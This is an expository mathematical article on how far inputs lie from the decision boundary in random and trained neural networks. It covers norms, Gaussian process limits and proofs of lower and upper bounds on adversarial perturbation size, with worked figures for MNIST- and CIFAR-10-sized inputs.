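# Distance to the decision boundary in random neural networks and in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10

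## Boundary distance, random networks and the two image datasets

A classifier is a function that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "whale" for a photograph. Neural networks do this well, but around 2013 researchers found that a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice can switch the label. One measure of this weakness is the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. Mathematicians can prove roughly how large this distance is in networks with random weights. It is not obvious that the proofs still apply to networks trained on real images, where researchers mostly have to measure the distance. Much of the evidence comes from two small image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

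### The distance from an input to the boundary

A network receives an image as a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space, where n is the input dimension. A two-class network maps an input x to a single number, the network output φ(x), whose sign is the label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label switches, which for a two-class network are the inputs with φ(x) = 0. A ten-class network computes ten numbers and picks the class with the largest, so its decision boundaries are where the two largest numbers are equal.

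An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change that carries an input across the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, computed one for a picture of a whale, after which the network's label was "turtle". Their formal definition takes the smallest change r that works:

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖ such that label(x + r) ≠ label(x)

This Δ(x) is the boundary distance of x. Its definition does not depend on the correct label, so misclassified photographs and images of pure noise also have boundary distances. The definition also works for a network with random weights, which has no task and hence no correct answers.

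For a linear classifier, φ(x) = w·x + b, a short formula gives the distance. Take two dimensions, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, so that the boundary is the line 3u + 4v = 5. At the input x = (2, 1) the output is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5. The shortest route to the line runs at right angles to it, along w, and has length

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖ = 5/5 = 1.

Subtracting (0.6, 0.8) from x gives (1.4, 0.2), where the output is zero and any further step in that direction flips the label. The numerator is the size of the output, and the denominator is the rate at which the output changes per unit of distance in the steepest direction. So an input can be close to the boundary because its output is small or because the slope is steep, and training could change either.

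### Norms and relative distance

The example used ordinary length, but there are other ways to measure the size of a change. The ℓ1 norm ‖r‖₁ adds up the absolute changes to all the entries. The ℓ2 norm ‖r‖₂ is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. The ℓ∞ norm ‖r‖∞ is the largest change to any single entry. (All three belong to one family, the ℓp norms: raise the absolute changes to the power p, add them, take the p-th root. ℓ∞ is the limit of large p.)

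The distance depends on the choice of norm. In the example above, the smallest ℓ1 change that reaches the boundary alters only the second coordinate, where the weight is larger, and has size 5/4 = 1.25. The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change to any coordinate, so both can move by the same amount, and 5/7, about 0.71, is enough.

These differences are mild in two dimensions but large in thousands. As an artificial example, suppose an input x has n entries, all equal to 1, and every entry changes by the same small amount ε.

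| | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of x | n | √n | 1 |
| Norm of the change | εn | ε√n | ε |
| Change divided by x | ε | ε | ε |
| Norm of the change when ε = 1/√n | √n | 1 | 1/√n |

With ε = 1/√n and n = 784, the dimension of an MNIST image, the change measures 28 in ℓ1, 1 in ℓ2 and 0.036 in ℓ∞. At n = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, it measures 55, 1 and 0.018. So as the dimension rises, the distance grows in ℓ1, stays the same in ℓ2 and shrinks in ℓ∞. When divided by the norm of x, the change is the same in all three norms, at 3.6% of the input for the smaller image and 1.8% for the larger one. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, call this ratio the relative distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had used the same ratio in ℓ2, averaged over a test set.

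The ratios agree exactly only because the change has the same size in every entry. If the change affects only one entry, by ε, its relative size is ε/n in ℓ1, ε/√n in ℓ2 and ε in ℓ∞. Relative distances in different norms are therefore comparable in how they scale, but their values are not interchangeable. The ratio is the same whether pixel values run from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1, but it depends on where zero is. Subtracting the average image from every input, a common preprocessing step, changes ‖x‖ and therefore the relative distance, even though no image moves relative to the boundary.

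Some of the theory concerns strings of n bits, each +1 or −1. The natural measure of distance between two strings is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which they differ. Flipping a bit changes its value by 2, so flipping h bits makes a change of ℓ1 size 2h and relative ℓ1 size 2h/n.

### Random networks and the Gaussian process limit

A random network has weights drawn from a fixed distribution and is not trained afterwards. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. Between layers the network applies a nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Usually the weights and biases are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero, and the variance of each weight is inversely proportional to the width of the previous layer. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) explain in *Exponential expressivity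 in deep neural networks through transient chaos* that this scaling keeps the previous layer's contribution to each neuron at about the same size, however wide that layer is.

Nobody uses a random network to recognise anything, but theorists study random networks partly because training normally starts from one. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) explicitly treats its random network as the network at initialization. The distance to the boundary at that point is a baseline, and any later change is due to training. Poole and colleagues wanted to know what a typical deep network computes, whereas earlier work had analysed particular functions. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) studied random networks in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* because the functions these networks produce make a good prior distribution in bounds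 on how well a trained network will do on new data.

The other reason is that the mathematics is tractable. The easiest case has no hidden layers. Let φ(x) = w·x, with n independent Gaussian weights of variance 1/n. For large n, the length of w is close to 1, while φ(x) is Gaussian with standard deviation ‖x‖/√n. The distance formula for linear classifiers then gives a relative ℓ2 distance of about |Z|/√n, where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. Its median is 0.67/√n, or 2.4% at n = 784 and 1.2% at n = 3,072. The factor 1/√n arises in this case only because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any given input, so the boundary passes close by.

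With hidden layers the output is no longer linear in x, and for layers of ordinary width it is not exactly Gaussian either. The Gaussian process limit restores the second property. Fix any finite set of inputs x₁, …, xₘ, and let the hidden layers grow infinitely wide. Over the random draw of the weights, the outputs on those inputs become jointly Gaussian:

(φ(x₁), …, φ(xₘ)) → N(0, Σ), where Σᵢⱼ = K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E[φ(xᵢ) φ(xⱼ)]

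The function K is the kernel. The limit follows from the central limit theorem, because each output is a sum of contributions from all the units in the last hidden layer, and a sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian. Radford Neal showed this for one hidden layer in the 1990s. In *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017), Lee, Bahri and colleagues extended it to deep networks by letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another. In *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Matthews, Rowland and colleagues proved a version in which the widths grow together.

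The kernel now contains all the information about the architecture. If K(x, y) is close to both K(x, x) and K(y, y), the outputs on x and y are nearly equal, and the two inputs share a label unless φ(x) is near zero. The distance to the boundary therefore depends on how quickly the correlation between the outputs decays as y moves away from x.

The probabilities in these theorems are over the random draw of the weights, with the input held fixed. Measurements on trained networks usually cover many images but only one or a few networks.

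### MNIST and CIFAR-10

MNIST contains 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. According to *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, the digits came from US Census Bureau employees and high-school students. Each image is a grid of 28 × 28 greyscale pixels, so n = 784. Pixel values run from 0 for background to 255 for ink, and the label is the digit, 0 to 9. The digit fits in a box of 20 × 20 pixels, so at least 384 of the 784 entries are blank. Blank pixels count towards n but add nothing to ‖x‖. In this respect, the artificial input with n equal entries is a poor model of an MNIST digit.

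CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 small colour photographs, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten classes, with 6,000 images in each: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so n = 3,072. The values are single bytes, so they again run from 0 to 255. The background is part of the photograph and is rarely blank. The task is also harder, since a dog can face any way and fill any part of the frame.

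MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have ten classes, but the theory mostly concerns two-class problems. Researchers who want a direct comparison merge the classes into two groups, such as odd and even digits, and train a network with a single output.

### Four things that could transfer

The claim that theory about random networks "transfers" to trained ones is too vague to test, because it can refer to at least four properties, and a trained network might have some of them but not others. The linear random classifier above has all four, so it is a useful reference.

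The relative distance to the decision boundary falls as 1/√n as the input dimension n grows. For random networks, De Palma and colleagues proved in 2021 that the distance is at least of this order. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020) proves that in most random ReLU networks whose layers narrow with depth, a change of this order is enough to cross the boundary, up to logarithmic factors. Testing the exponent on trained networks requires the same task at several values of n. Comparing MNIST with CIFAR-10 is not a valid test because the colour, subject matter and difficulty change along with the dimension, which rises about fourfold and so roughly halves 1/√n.

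(b) *Magnitude.* The claim is that, at a fixed n, training leaves the distance about the same. This is independent of the exponent, because if training cut every distance to a tenth at every n, the 1/√n law would still hold but the predicted distances would be ten times too large. The constants in the proofs are not sharp, so distances in trained networks are best compared with those measured in random networks of the same architecture, on the same images. Agreement to within an order of magnitude would be a much weaker finding than agreement to within 10%.

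(c) *The distribution.* In theory, the share of inputs within distance r of the boundary should grow linearly in r, at least for small r, and an input's distance should be proportional to |φ(x)|. De Palma and colleagues derived the proportionality in 2018 for strings of bits. A Gaussian output has nearly constant probability density around zero. It lies within 0.1 standard deviations of zero 8% of the time, within 0.2 about 16% and within 0.4 about 31%. If distance is proportional to |φ(x)|, the share of inputs near the boundary therefore also grows almost linearly with distance. After training, the output may not be Gaussian. The usual training loss falls as |φ(x)| grows on correctly labelled training images, so training tends to leave few outputs near zero. Distance could still be proportional to |φ(x)| even if the share of inputs no longer grew linearly in r.

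(d) The proposed mechanism is that the network is nearly linear around a typical input, over a region large enough to reach the boundary. If so, the formula from the two-dimensional example still works, with the gradient of φ at x in place of w, and the distance is about |φ(x)| / ‖∇φ(x)‖. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) shows that one step along the gradient is enough to change the label in random two-layer networks, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to networks with more layers. In a trained network, one can test the mechanism by taking a single gradient step of the length the formula gives and checking whether the label flips. A network could have the predicted distance for some other reason and fail this test, if its output bends sharply on the way to the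 boundary.

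## Proofs that random networks keep a minimum distance from the boundary

A random linear classifier has a flat boundary, so one formula gives its distance from any input. Hidden layers bend the boundary, which could then come close to the input from any direction, so proving a lower bound on the distance means ruling out a nearby boundary in every direction. De Palma and colleagues proved such a bound in 2018 for strings of bits, where the possible changes form a finite list, and in 2021 for real-valued inputs such as images. Both proofs use the kernel of the Gaussian process limit.

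### The kernel on strings of bits

All strings of n bits have the same ℓ2 norm, √n, and this simplifies the kernel of a fully connected random network to

K(x, y) = Q · F(x·y/n), with F(1) = 1.

Q is the variance of the output, which is the same for every string, and F gives the correlation between the outputs on x and y. Two strings at Hamming distance h have x·y = n − 2h, so their outputs have correlation F(1 − 2h/n).

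A recursion through the layers gives F. In a ReLU network without biases, the first layer of weights leaves the correlation t between two strings as it is, and each hidden layer then applies the function

Ψ(t) = [√(1 − t²) + (π − arccos t)·t] / π.

For instance, Ψ(0) = 1/π, so two unrelated strings have outputs with a correlation of 0.32 after a single hidden layer. The boundary distance depends on the other end of the range, where the strings are almost identical. There

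F(t) = 1 − F′(1)·(1 − t) + a term of order (1 − t)^(3/2).

The slope F′(1) measures how fast the outputs lose their correlation as the strings move apart. De Palma and colleagues proved that for ReLU it is positive and at most 1. It equals 1 at every depth if the network has no biases. Biases lower the slope because they add the same amount for every input, which makes the outputs more alike.

For n = 784 and F′(1) = 1, the outputs before and after one flip have a correlation of about 0.997. Their difference has standard deviation 2√(Q/784), which is about 7% of √Q, the typical size of an output, so one flip seldom changes the label. If a classifier instead labelled every string by a coin toss, about half of the 784 strings one flip away would have the other label.

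### How many flips change the label

Fix a string x and suppose that φ(x) = z√Q for some z > 0. Given this, the output on a string y at distance h is Gaussian with mean F·z√Q and variance Q(1 − F²), where F stands for F(1 − 2h/n). For small h the mean has hardly moved from z√Q, and the standard deviation is about 2√(Q F′(1) h/n). The chance that y has the other label is therefore about

P(Z > (z/2)·√(n/(F′(1)h))),

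where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. This chance is tiny, but the number of strings at distance h is huge, and the product of the two is the expected number of strings with the other label. Here are the figures for n = 784, F′(1) = 1 and z = 0.8, which is close to the average of |φ(x)|/√Q:

| Flips h | Strings at distance h | Chance for each string | Expected number with the other label |
|---|---|---|---|
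| 2 | 3.1 × 10⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 | 8.0 × 10⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.004 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 170 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10¹² | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 670,000 |

The expected number jumps from almost nothing to a large figure within a single flip. The theorem locates this jump for large n. Write h = a√(n/ln n). The logarithm of the number of strings is then about (a/2)·√(n ln n), and the logarithm of the chance for each string is about −(z²/(8F′(1)a))·√(n ln n). The two cancel when a = z/(2√F′(1)). For smaller a the expected number tends to zero as n grows, and for larger a it tends to infinity. Since z = |φ(x)|/√Q, the threshold is

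h*(x) = |φ(x)| / (2√(Q F′(1))) · √(n/ln n).

A Gaussian variable with variance Q has an average absolute value of √(2Q/π), so the average of h* over random networks is √(n/(2π F′(1) ln n)). With F′(1) = 1 this is

√(n/(2π ln n)).

At n = 784, ln n is 6.66 and the average is √(784/41.9), or about 4.33 flips. For an individual string at this n, h* is 5.4 times |φ(x)|/√Q. The boundary is therefore about 11 flips away when the output is two standard deviations from zero, but a single flip may be enough to reach it when the output is a tenth of a standard deviation from zero.

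The theorem justifies h* as a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, but it does not prove that h* is the distance itself. If the expected number of strings with the other label is 0.004, then at most 0.4% of networks have any such string. But an expected number of 170 does not show that most networks have one. The outputs on overlapping strings are strongly correlated, so a minority of networks with very many such strings could account for the whole average. De Palma and colleagues nevertheless treat h* as the distance, and in their simulations of random networks the prefactor came within 1.5% of 1/√(2π).

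The linear case makes this reading plausible. There φ(x) is a sum of terms wᵢxᵢ, with weights of variance Q/n, and the way to reach the boundary in the fewest flips is to flip the bits with the largest weights among those whose terms have the same sign as φ(x). When h is of order √n, the h-th largest of n Gaussian weights is about √(ln n) standard deviations from zero. Each flip then moves the output about 2√(Q ln n/n) closer to zero, and reaching zero takes exactly h* flips. For deep networks, De Palma and colleagues give a rougher argument of the same kind, which treats the effects of the n possible flips as independent. It gives a prefactor of 1/√8, or 0.354, compared with 0.399 in the theorem.

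The figure of 4.33 is also only a leading-order estimate. The ratio of the next term in the exponent to the leading term is ln(ln n/a²)/ln n, which goes to zero very slowly as n grows and is still 0.56 at n = 784 and a = 0.4. This is why the expected number in the table passes one between three and four flips, somewhat earlier than the formula predicts.

Flipping 4.33 bits changes the input by a relative ℓ1 distance of 1.1%, which falls as 1/√n up to logarithms. The relative ℓ2 distance is larger. Flipping h bits makes a change of ℓ2 norm 2√h, here 4.2, which is 15% of the string's norm of 28. Because bits cannot change slightly, the change cannot be kept short in ℓ2 by spreading it over every entry, so the relative ℓ2 distance falls only as n^(−1/4), again up to logarithms. The bit-string theorem is therefore best read as a result about ℓ1.

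De Palma and colleagues suggest that their theorems extend to all points on a sphere if the squared Euclidean distance replaces the Hamming distance. The kernel does extend in this way, but the count of strings does not. Taken literally, their suggestion would put the nearest boundary at an ℓ2 distance of order n^(1/4), whereas a random linear classifier's boundary lies about |Z| from an input of length √n.

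### Flipping bits at random

If someone flips bits without looking at the weights, each flip still changes the output by about 2√(Q F′(1)/n), but the changes have random signs and mostly cancel. If they were independent, the total change after h flips would have variance 4hQF′(1)/n. This reaches Q, the variance of the output, at h = n/(4F′(1)), which is at least n/4. For n = 784, that is at least 196 flips, compared with about four when the flips are well chosen.

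De Palma and colleagues prove the linear growth without assuming independence. Take any sequence of strings that starts at x and flips one new bit at every step. The expected number of steps before the label changes is at least t₀n, where t₀ is a positive constant that depends only on F. (A sequence in which the label never changes counts as n steps.)

The proof rescales step i to a time i/n between 0 and 1. The output at step i has the same distribution as √Q times a Gaussian process at that time, whose covariance, F(1 − 2|s − t|), does not depend on n. The Kolmogorov continuity theorem shows that the paths of this process are continuous with probability one. A continuous path that starts away from zero keeps its sign for some positive time, and t₀ is the average of that time. The argument does not give a value for t₀. The estimate of n/4 steps is still heuristic, and simulations give a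 number closer to n/3.

So the boundary is close to x only along a few directions, which depend on the weights.

### The theorem for real-valued inputs

A ball of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points, so one can no longer count them. De Palma and colleagues bound the maximum of a Gaussian process over the ball instead. They measure how far apart two inputs are for the network by

d(x, y)² = K(x, x) − 2K(x, y) + K(y, y),

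which equals the average of (φ(x) − φ(y))² over random networks. In other words, d(x, y) is the typical change in the output between x and y. The theorem needs two constants, C and M, such that for all inputs

√K(x, x) ≥ C‖x‖₂ and d(x, y) ≤ MC‖x − y‖₂.

The first condition keeps the typical output from being too small, and the second keeps it from changing too fast. C only sets the scale of the output and cancels out of the final result, while M remains. If an input changes by 1% of its length, the output typically changes by at most M% of C‖x‖₂. A random linear classifier with weights of variance 1/n satisfies both conditions with equality for C = 1/√n and M = 1.

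The theorem concerns a fixed input x₀ and a failure probability δ between 0 and 1. If

r ≤ ‖x₀‖₂ · δ√π / [M(12√(ln 4n) + 8 ln n·√(ln 2n) + 2√π)],

then with probability at least 1 − δ over the random weights, no input within ℓ1 distance r of x₀ has the other label. When the entries of x₀ are of order one, ‖x₀‖₂ grows as √n and so, up to logarithmic factors, does the guaranteed ℓ1 distance. The relative distance falls as 1/√n.

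The proof begins by conditioning on φ(x₀) = φ₀, which one can take to be positive. Given this value, the output elsewhere splits into a predictable part and a remainder:

φ(x) = φ₀ · K(x, x₀)/K(x₀, x₀) − ϕ(x).

The remainder ϕ is a Gaussian process with mean zero that vanishes at x₀. Inside a small ball, the predictable part stays close to φ₀ and is at least κφ₀, where κ = 1 − MCr/√K(x₀, x₀). The boundary can therefore enter the ball only if the remainder reaches κφ₀ somewhere inside it.

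How high does the remainder usually climb? Dudley's theorem bounds the expected maximum of a Gaussian process by an integral over the number of small balls needed to cover the region. For the ℓ1 ball this number is surprisingly modest. Let N(ε) be the number of Euclidean balls of radius ε that cover the ℓ1 ball of radius 1. Then

N(ε) ≤ (2n)^(1/ε²) for ε between 1/√n and 1.

The small balls are centred at rounded points. If a point's absolute entries add up to at most 1, each entry is rounded towards zero to a multiple of 1/m. Fewer than m entries can exceed 1/m, so most round to zero, and the point moves by at most 1/√m in Euclidean length. The rounded points have few nonzero entries, so there are few of them. For radii ε above 1/√n, the integrand in Dudley's integral is then √(ln 2n)/ε, which contributes ½ ln n·√(ln 2n). Radii below 1/√n add at most ¾√(ln 4n). The expected maximum S of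 the remainder is therefore at most MCr times a power of ln n, even though the ball has n dimensions.

The linear classifier again shows why. Over an ℓ1 ball of radius r, w·x can change by at most r times the largest absolute weight, which is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations of a weight. Over an ℓ2 ball of the same radius, it can change by at most r times the length of w, which is about √n standard deviations.

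The maximum could sometimes be much larger than its average, but the Borell–TIS inequality limits how likely this is. The probability that the maximum exceeds S by more than t is at most exp(−t²/(2σ²)), where σ is the largest standard deviation of the remainder at any single point of the ball. Here σ is at most MCr in any dimension.

The last step averages over φ₀. If φ₀ is below S/κ, the proof concedes the case and counts it as a failure. If φ₀ is larger, the Borell–TIS inequality makes a failure unlikely. Since φ(x₀) has a Gaussian density of at most 1/√(2πK(x₀, x₀)), the total comes to

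P(boundary enters the ball) ≤ (√(2/π)·S + σ) / (κ√K(x₀, x₀)).

S and σ have upper bounds proportional to r, and κ is close to 1 for small r, so the failure probability grows in proportion to r. Failures come almost entirely from networks in which φ(x₀) falls in a narrow band around zero, whose width is proportional to r. This leads to the prediction that the share of inputs within distance r of the boundary grows linearly, although the theorem proves only a linear upper bound on that share.

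### Other norms and fixed directions

The versions for other norms take one line. For any change v,

‖v‖₁ ≤ n^(1−1/p) · ‖v‖ₚ,

so the ℓp ball of radius r/n^(1−1/p) lies inside the ℓ1 ball of radius r and inherits its guarantee. For inputs with entries of order one, the guaranteed distance is then of order n^(1/p − 1/2), up to logarithms, which makes the relative distance of order 1/√n in every norm. In ℓ2 there is little room for improvement. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that a random linear classifier already needs a change of order ‖x‖₂/√n. Hidden layers therefore bring the boundary closer by logarithmic factors at most, as long as M stays constant.

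The paper also has a counterpart to the theorem on random flips. Choose a direction without looking at the weights and walk from x₀ in a straight line. With probability at least 1 − δ the label stays the same up to an ℓ2 distance of

π‖x₀‖₂δ / (2M + π).

The proof uses Rice's formula, which gives the expected number of zeros of a Gaussian process along a line. The formula contains no logarithms and no power of n other than the one in ‖x₀‖₂. An input can move a fixed fraction of its distance to the origin, in any direction chosen in advance, before its label is likely to change.

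### The size of the guarantee for a CIFAR-10-sized image

Take an image with n = 3,072 values, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average of a squared value is 1/3, so ‖x₀‖₂ is about √1,024 = 32, and ‖x₀‖₁ is about 1,536. In the bound, 12√(ln 4n) is 36.8, 8 ln n·√(ln 2n) is 189.7 and 2√π is 3.5, which add up to 230. With M = 1, the guaranteed ℓ1 radius is

r = 32 × 1.772 × δ/230 ≈ 0.25δ.

For an even chance of success, δ = 0.5, this ℓ1 radius is 0.12. On a pixel scale from 0 to 255, that is a total of 31 grey levels across all 3,072 values. It is 0.008% of ‖x₀‖₁, whereas 1/√n is 1.8%. The corresponding ℓ2 radius is 0.0044δ and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.00008δ. Along a single direction chosen in advance, the guaranteed ℓ2 distance is much larger, at 20δ.

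M depends on the architecture. De Palma and colleagues go through the network layer by layer and show that, for ReLU networks,

M = √(pixels in the input / pixels just before flattening).

Flattening turns a convolutional network's grid of pixels into a single list. Convolutions, ReLUs and skip connections that keep the grid at its full size leave M at 1, and so does a fully connected network, which can be treated as having a single pixel with n channels. Pooling over blocks of k pixels multiplies M by √k. Pooling adds up the values in each block, and in the worst case a change to the input shifts all k values in the same direction. The squared change in the sum can then be k times the sum of the squared changes, while the variance of the sum might be no larger than the sum of the variances. The factor of √k is needed because the bound has to hold even if both happen at once.

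| Grid just before flattening | Pixel ratio | M | Guaranteed ℓ1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 1 | 1 | 0.25δ |
| 8 × 8 | 1/16 | 4 | 0.06δ |
| 1 × 1 | 1/1,024 | 32 | 0.008δ |

The middle row corresponds to the residual network in the paper's experiments, which halves the height and width of the image twice. The last row corresponds to a network that averages over the whole grid before its output, as many image classifiers do. In that case M grows as the square root of the number of pixels and cancels the √n from ‖x₀‖₂, so the guaranteed ℓ1 distance no longer grows with the size of the image. Such networks are not necessarily more fragile in practice, since M describes a worst case, but the theorem no longer implies the 1/√n law for them.

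Even with M = 1, the theorem's constant is far too small. The theorem applies to random linear classifiers, for which the distance can be calculated directly. The largest of 3,072 Gaussian weights is about 3.7 standard deviations from zero, so the ℓ1 distance to the boundary is about 32|Z|/3.7, or 8.7|Z|. For small δ, a fraction δ of networks have their boundary within about 11δ of the input. The theorem guarantees 0.25δ, which is more than forty times smaller. De Palma and colleagues say that the prefactor is not sharp, because neither Dudley's theorem nor the estimate of the covering number has the best possible constant.

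A measured distance far above 0.25δ is therefore consistent with the theorem but hardly evidence for it. Experiments can test how the distance grows with n, though the logarithms in the bound complicate the comparison. From n = 784 to n = 3,072, √n rises by a factor of 1.98, but the bound for uniform random images rises by only 1.57 because its denominator grows from 182 to 230. Over this range the bound grows roughly as n^(0.33), so measured distances that follow √n closely would grow faster than the proof requires.

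### Activation functions and depth

The ℓ1 bound does not depend on the variances of the weights and biases because the networks use ReLU. Doubling the weights of a ReLU layer without biases only doubles its output and doesn't change the sign. With tanh, which flattens out for large arguments, the size of the weights matters.

Poole and colleagues found that random tanh networks have two phases. With small weights, two nearby inputs become more alike from layer to layer. With large weights, the network is in a chaotic phase where nearby inputs drift apart, and each layer multiplies the squared distance between them by a factor χ greater than 1. F′(1) then grows roughly as χ^L, where L is the number of hidden layers. The number of flips h* still scales as √(n/ln n), but its prefactor shrinks as χ^(−L/2). With χ = 1.5 and 20 layers, it falls by a factor of 58. At n = 784, the average of 4.33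 flips would drop to 0.07, which is too small to be a meaningful number of flips. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that at finite n and L, the depth can matter as much as the dimension. In the ℓ1 theorem, M takes the place of √F′(1), so that bound shrinks with depth in the same way.

*Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a result about the area of the boundary. For infinitely wide random networks with inputs on a sphere, the expected area of the set where φ(x) takes a given value is proportional to κ′(1)^(L/2), where κ′(1) is the slope of the correlation function for a single layer. Since κ′(1)^(L/2) is the square root of F′(1), the factor that divides the distance also multiplies the area. The expected area stays constant with depth for ReLU and grows exponentially in the chaotic case.

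Di Lillo and colleagues also cover step functions, which jump from 0 to 1. With these, the level sets are fractals of infinite expected area, because the correlation has infinite slope at t = 1. The 2018 paper describes its theorems as valid for any activation function, but they require F′(1) to be finite.

### Finite width

The theorems are exact only for infinitely wide layers. The usual Gaussian process limit covers any finite set of inputs, while the ℓ1 theorem is about all the inputs in a ball. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026) stress in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* that convergence on every finite set does not imply convergence of the whole function.

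For fully connected networks, two papers prove convergence as random functions, not only at finite sets of inputs. *Large-width functional asymptotics for deep Gaussian neural networks* (Bracale, Favaro and colleagues, 2021) proves it for deep networks with Gaussian weights. *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (Hanin, 2021) proves it for a wide range of weight distributions and nonlinearities, on any closed and bounded set of inputs. Both keep the input dimension fixed while the layers widen. For convolutional networks, the limit theorem that De Palma and colleagues cite covers only finite sets of inputs.

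The known bounds on how quickly networks become Gaussian as width grows are weak for ReLU. Wiederhold and colleagues list only one rate for whole functions that covers ReLU, with an error of about m^(−1/(8n−2)) for one hidden layer of width m. At n = 784, halving this error bound would require multiplying the width by 2^6270. The rate for polynomial activations, m^(−1/2), is far better, so the ReLU figure probably reflects the proof technique more than the networks. The bit-string theorem has a different weakness, because it relies on probabilities such as 5 × 10⁻¹¹, far out in the tail of the distribution, where a sum of finitely many terms is least likely to look Gaussian.

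A separate line of work avoids the limit. The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. The boundary distance of x is at least |φ(x)| divided by this constant. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, determined the constant up to a fixed factor for ReLU networks of finite width without biases. In their scaling, |φ(x)| is typically of order ‖x‖₂, and the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is of order √(n ln(eL)). The relative ℓ2 distance is therefore typically at least of order 1/√(n ln(eL)). This bound has no logarithm of n and depends only very slowly on depth.

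This result is cleaner than the ℓ2 version of the 2021 theorem, but it requires a width at least of order nL⁶ln(eL), which for n = 784 and two hidden layers is 85,000 times an unknown constant. The method is also much weaker in ℓ1. The ℓ1 Lipschitz constant is again of order √(n ln(eL)), so the guaranteed ℓ1 distance stays constant as n grows, whereas in the 2021 theorem it grows almost as √n. This is because a Lipschitz constant reflects the steepest slope anywhere, and somewhere in the input space the slope lies almost entirely along one coordinate. The 2021 proof concerns only the neighbourhood of x₀, where this is very unlikely.

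### One fixed input, many random networks

The probability in both theorems is over the weights, so they apply only to inputs chosen without knowing the weights. No such guarantee could hold for all inputs of one network, because every network that outputs both labels has inputs on its boundary. For a collection of images, the theorems bound the share that lie within distance r of the boundary, averaged over random networks. In a single network the share can be well above or below that average, because similar images have correlated outputs and tend to be near the boundary together.

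After training, a network's weights are no longer independent of its inputs. De Palma and colleagues extend their guarantee to Bayesian training by assuming that a random network of the same kind generated the labels. Gradient descent on real labels, however, fits the weights to the same images whose distances to the boundary we want to know.

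## Proofs that random networks have adversarial examples nearby

Proving that the boundary distance is about ‖x‖/√n requires an upper bound as well as a lower bound, because a lower bound would still hold if the boundary were much farther away or if the network gave every input the same label. An upper bound requires showing that some perturbation of about that size reaches the boundary. In random networks, a single step along the gradient usually does, and papers since 2020 have proved this for more and more kinds of network.

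### Why one gradient step is enough

Scale the input so that ‖x‖ = √n, which is 28 for n = 784. A step of length 1 is then a relative change of 1/√n. The argument in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* rests on three facts, which hold with high probability over the weights:

- The output |φ(x)| is of order 1.
- The gradient norm ‖∇φ(x)‖ is of order 1.
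- The gradient barely changes within a ball around x whose radius is much larger than 1, though still much smaller than √n.

If the output is about 1 and drops by about 1 per unit of distance, a step of constant length takes it past zero, provided the slope doesn't change on the way.

The sizes of the output and the gradient follow from averaging over many neurons, but the stability of the gradient is harder to prove. With a smooth activation function, the curvature of φ at x in any one direction is roughly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of order 1/n. The largest curvature over all directions is greater, because n-dimensional space has exponentially many clearly different directions, and the maximum of that many Gaussian variables is about √n standard deviations. The largest curvature is therefore of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, so a step of length R changes the gradient by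 about R/√n. This change is negligible for R = 1 and becomes comparable to the gradient only when R approaches √n, the length of the input.

A short lemma turns this into an adversarial example. Take a step of length |η|/‖∇φ(x)‖ along the gradient, which would change the output by exactly η if φ were linear. Let ρ be the largest change in the gradient, as a fraction of ‖∇φ(x)‖, over all points within that distance of x. Then

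|φ(x + η∇φ(x)/‖∇φ(x)‖²) − (φ(x) + η)| ≤ |η|ρ.

The proof integrates the slope along the path. With η = −2φ(x), the linear prediction for the new output is −φ(x), and the error is at most 2ρ|φ(x)|, so the label flips whenever ρ is below 1/2.

The same reasoning also limits how close the boundary can be, because the slope inside the ball never exceeds (1 + ρ)‖∇φ(x)‖. If ρ < 1/2 over the ball of radius 2|φ(x)|/‖∇φ(x)‖, the boundary distance satisfies

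|φ(x)| / ((1 + ρ)‖∇φ(x)‖) ≤ Δ(x) ≤ |φ(x)| / ((1 − ρ)‖∇φ(x)‖).

If a network φ is nearly linear in every direction around x, the distance from x to its decision boundary is therefore close to |φ(x)|/‖∇φ(x)‖.

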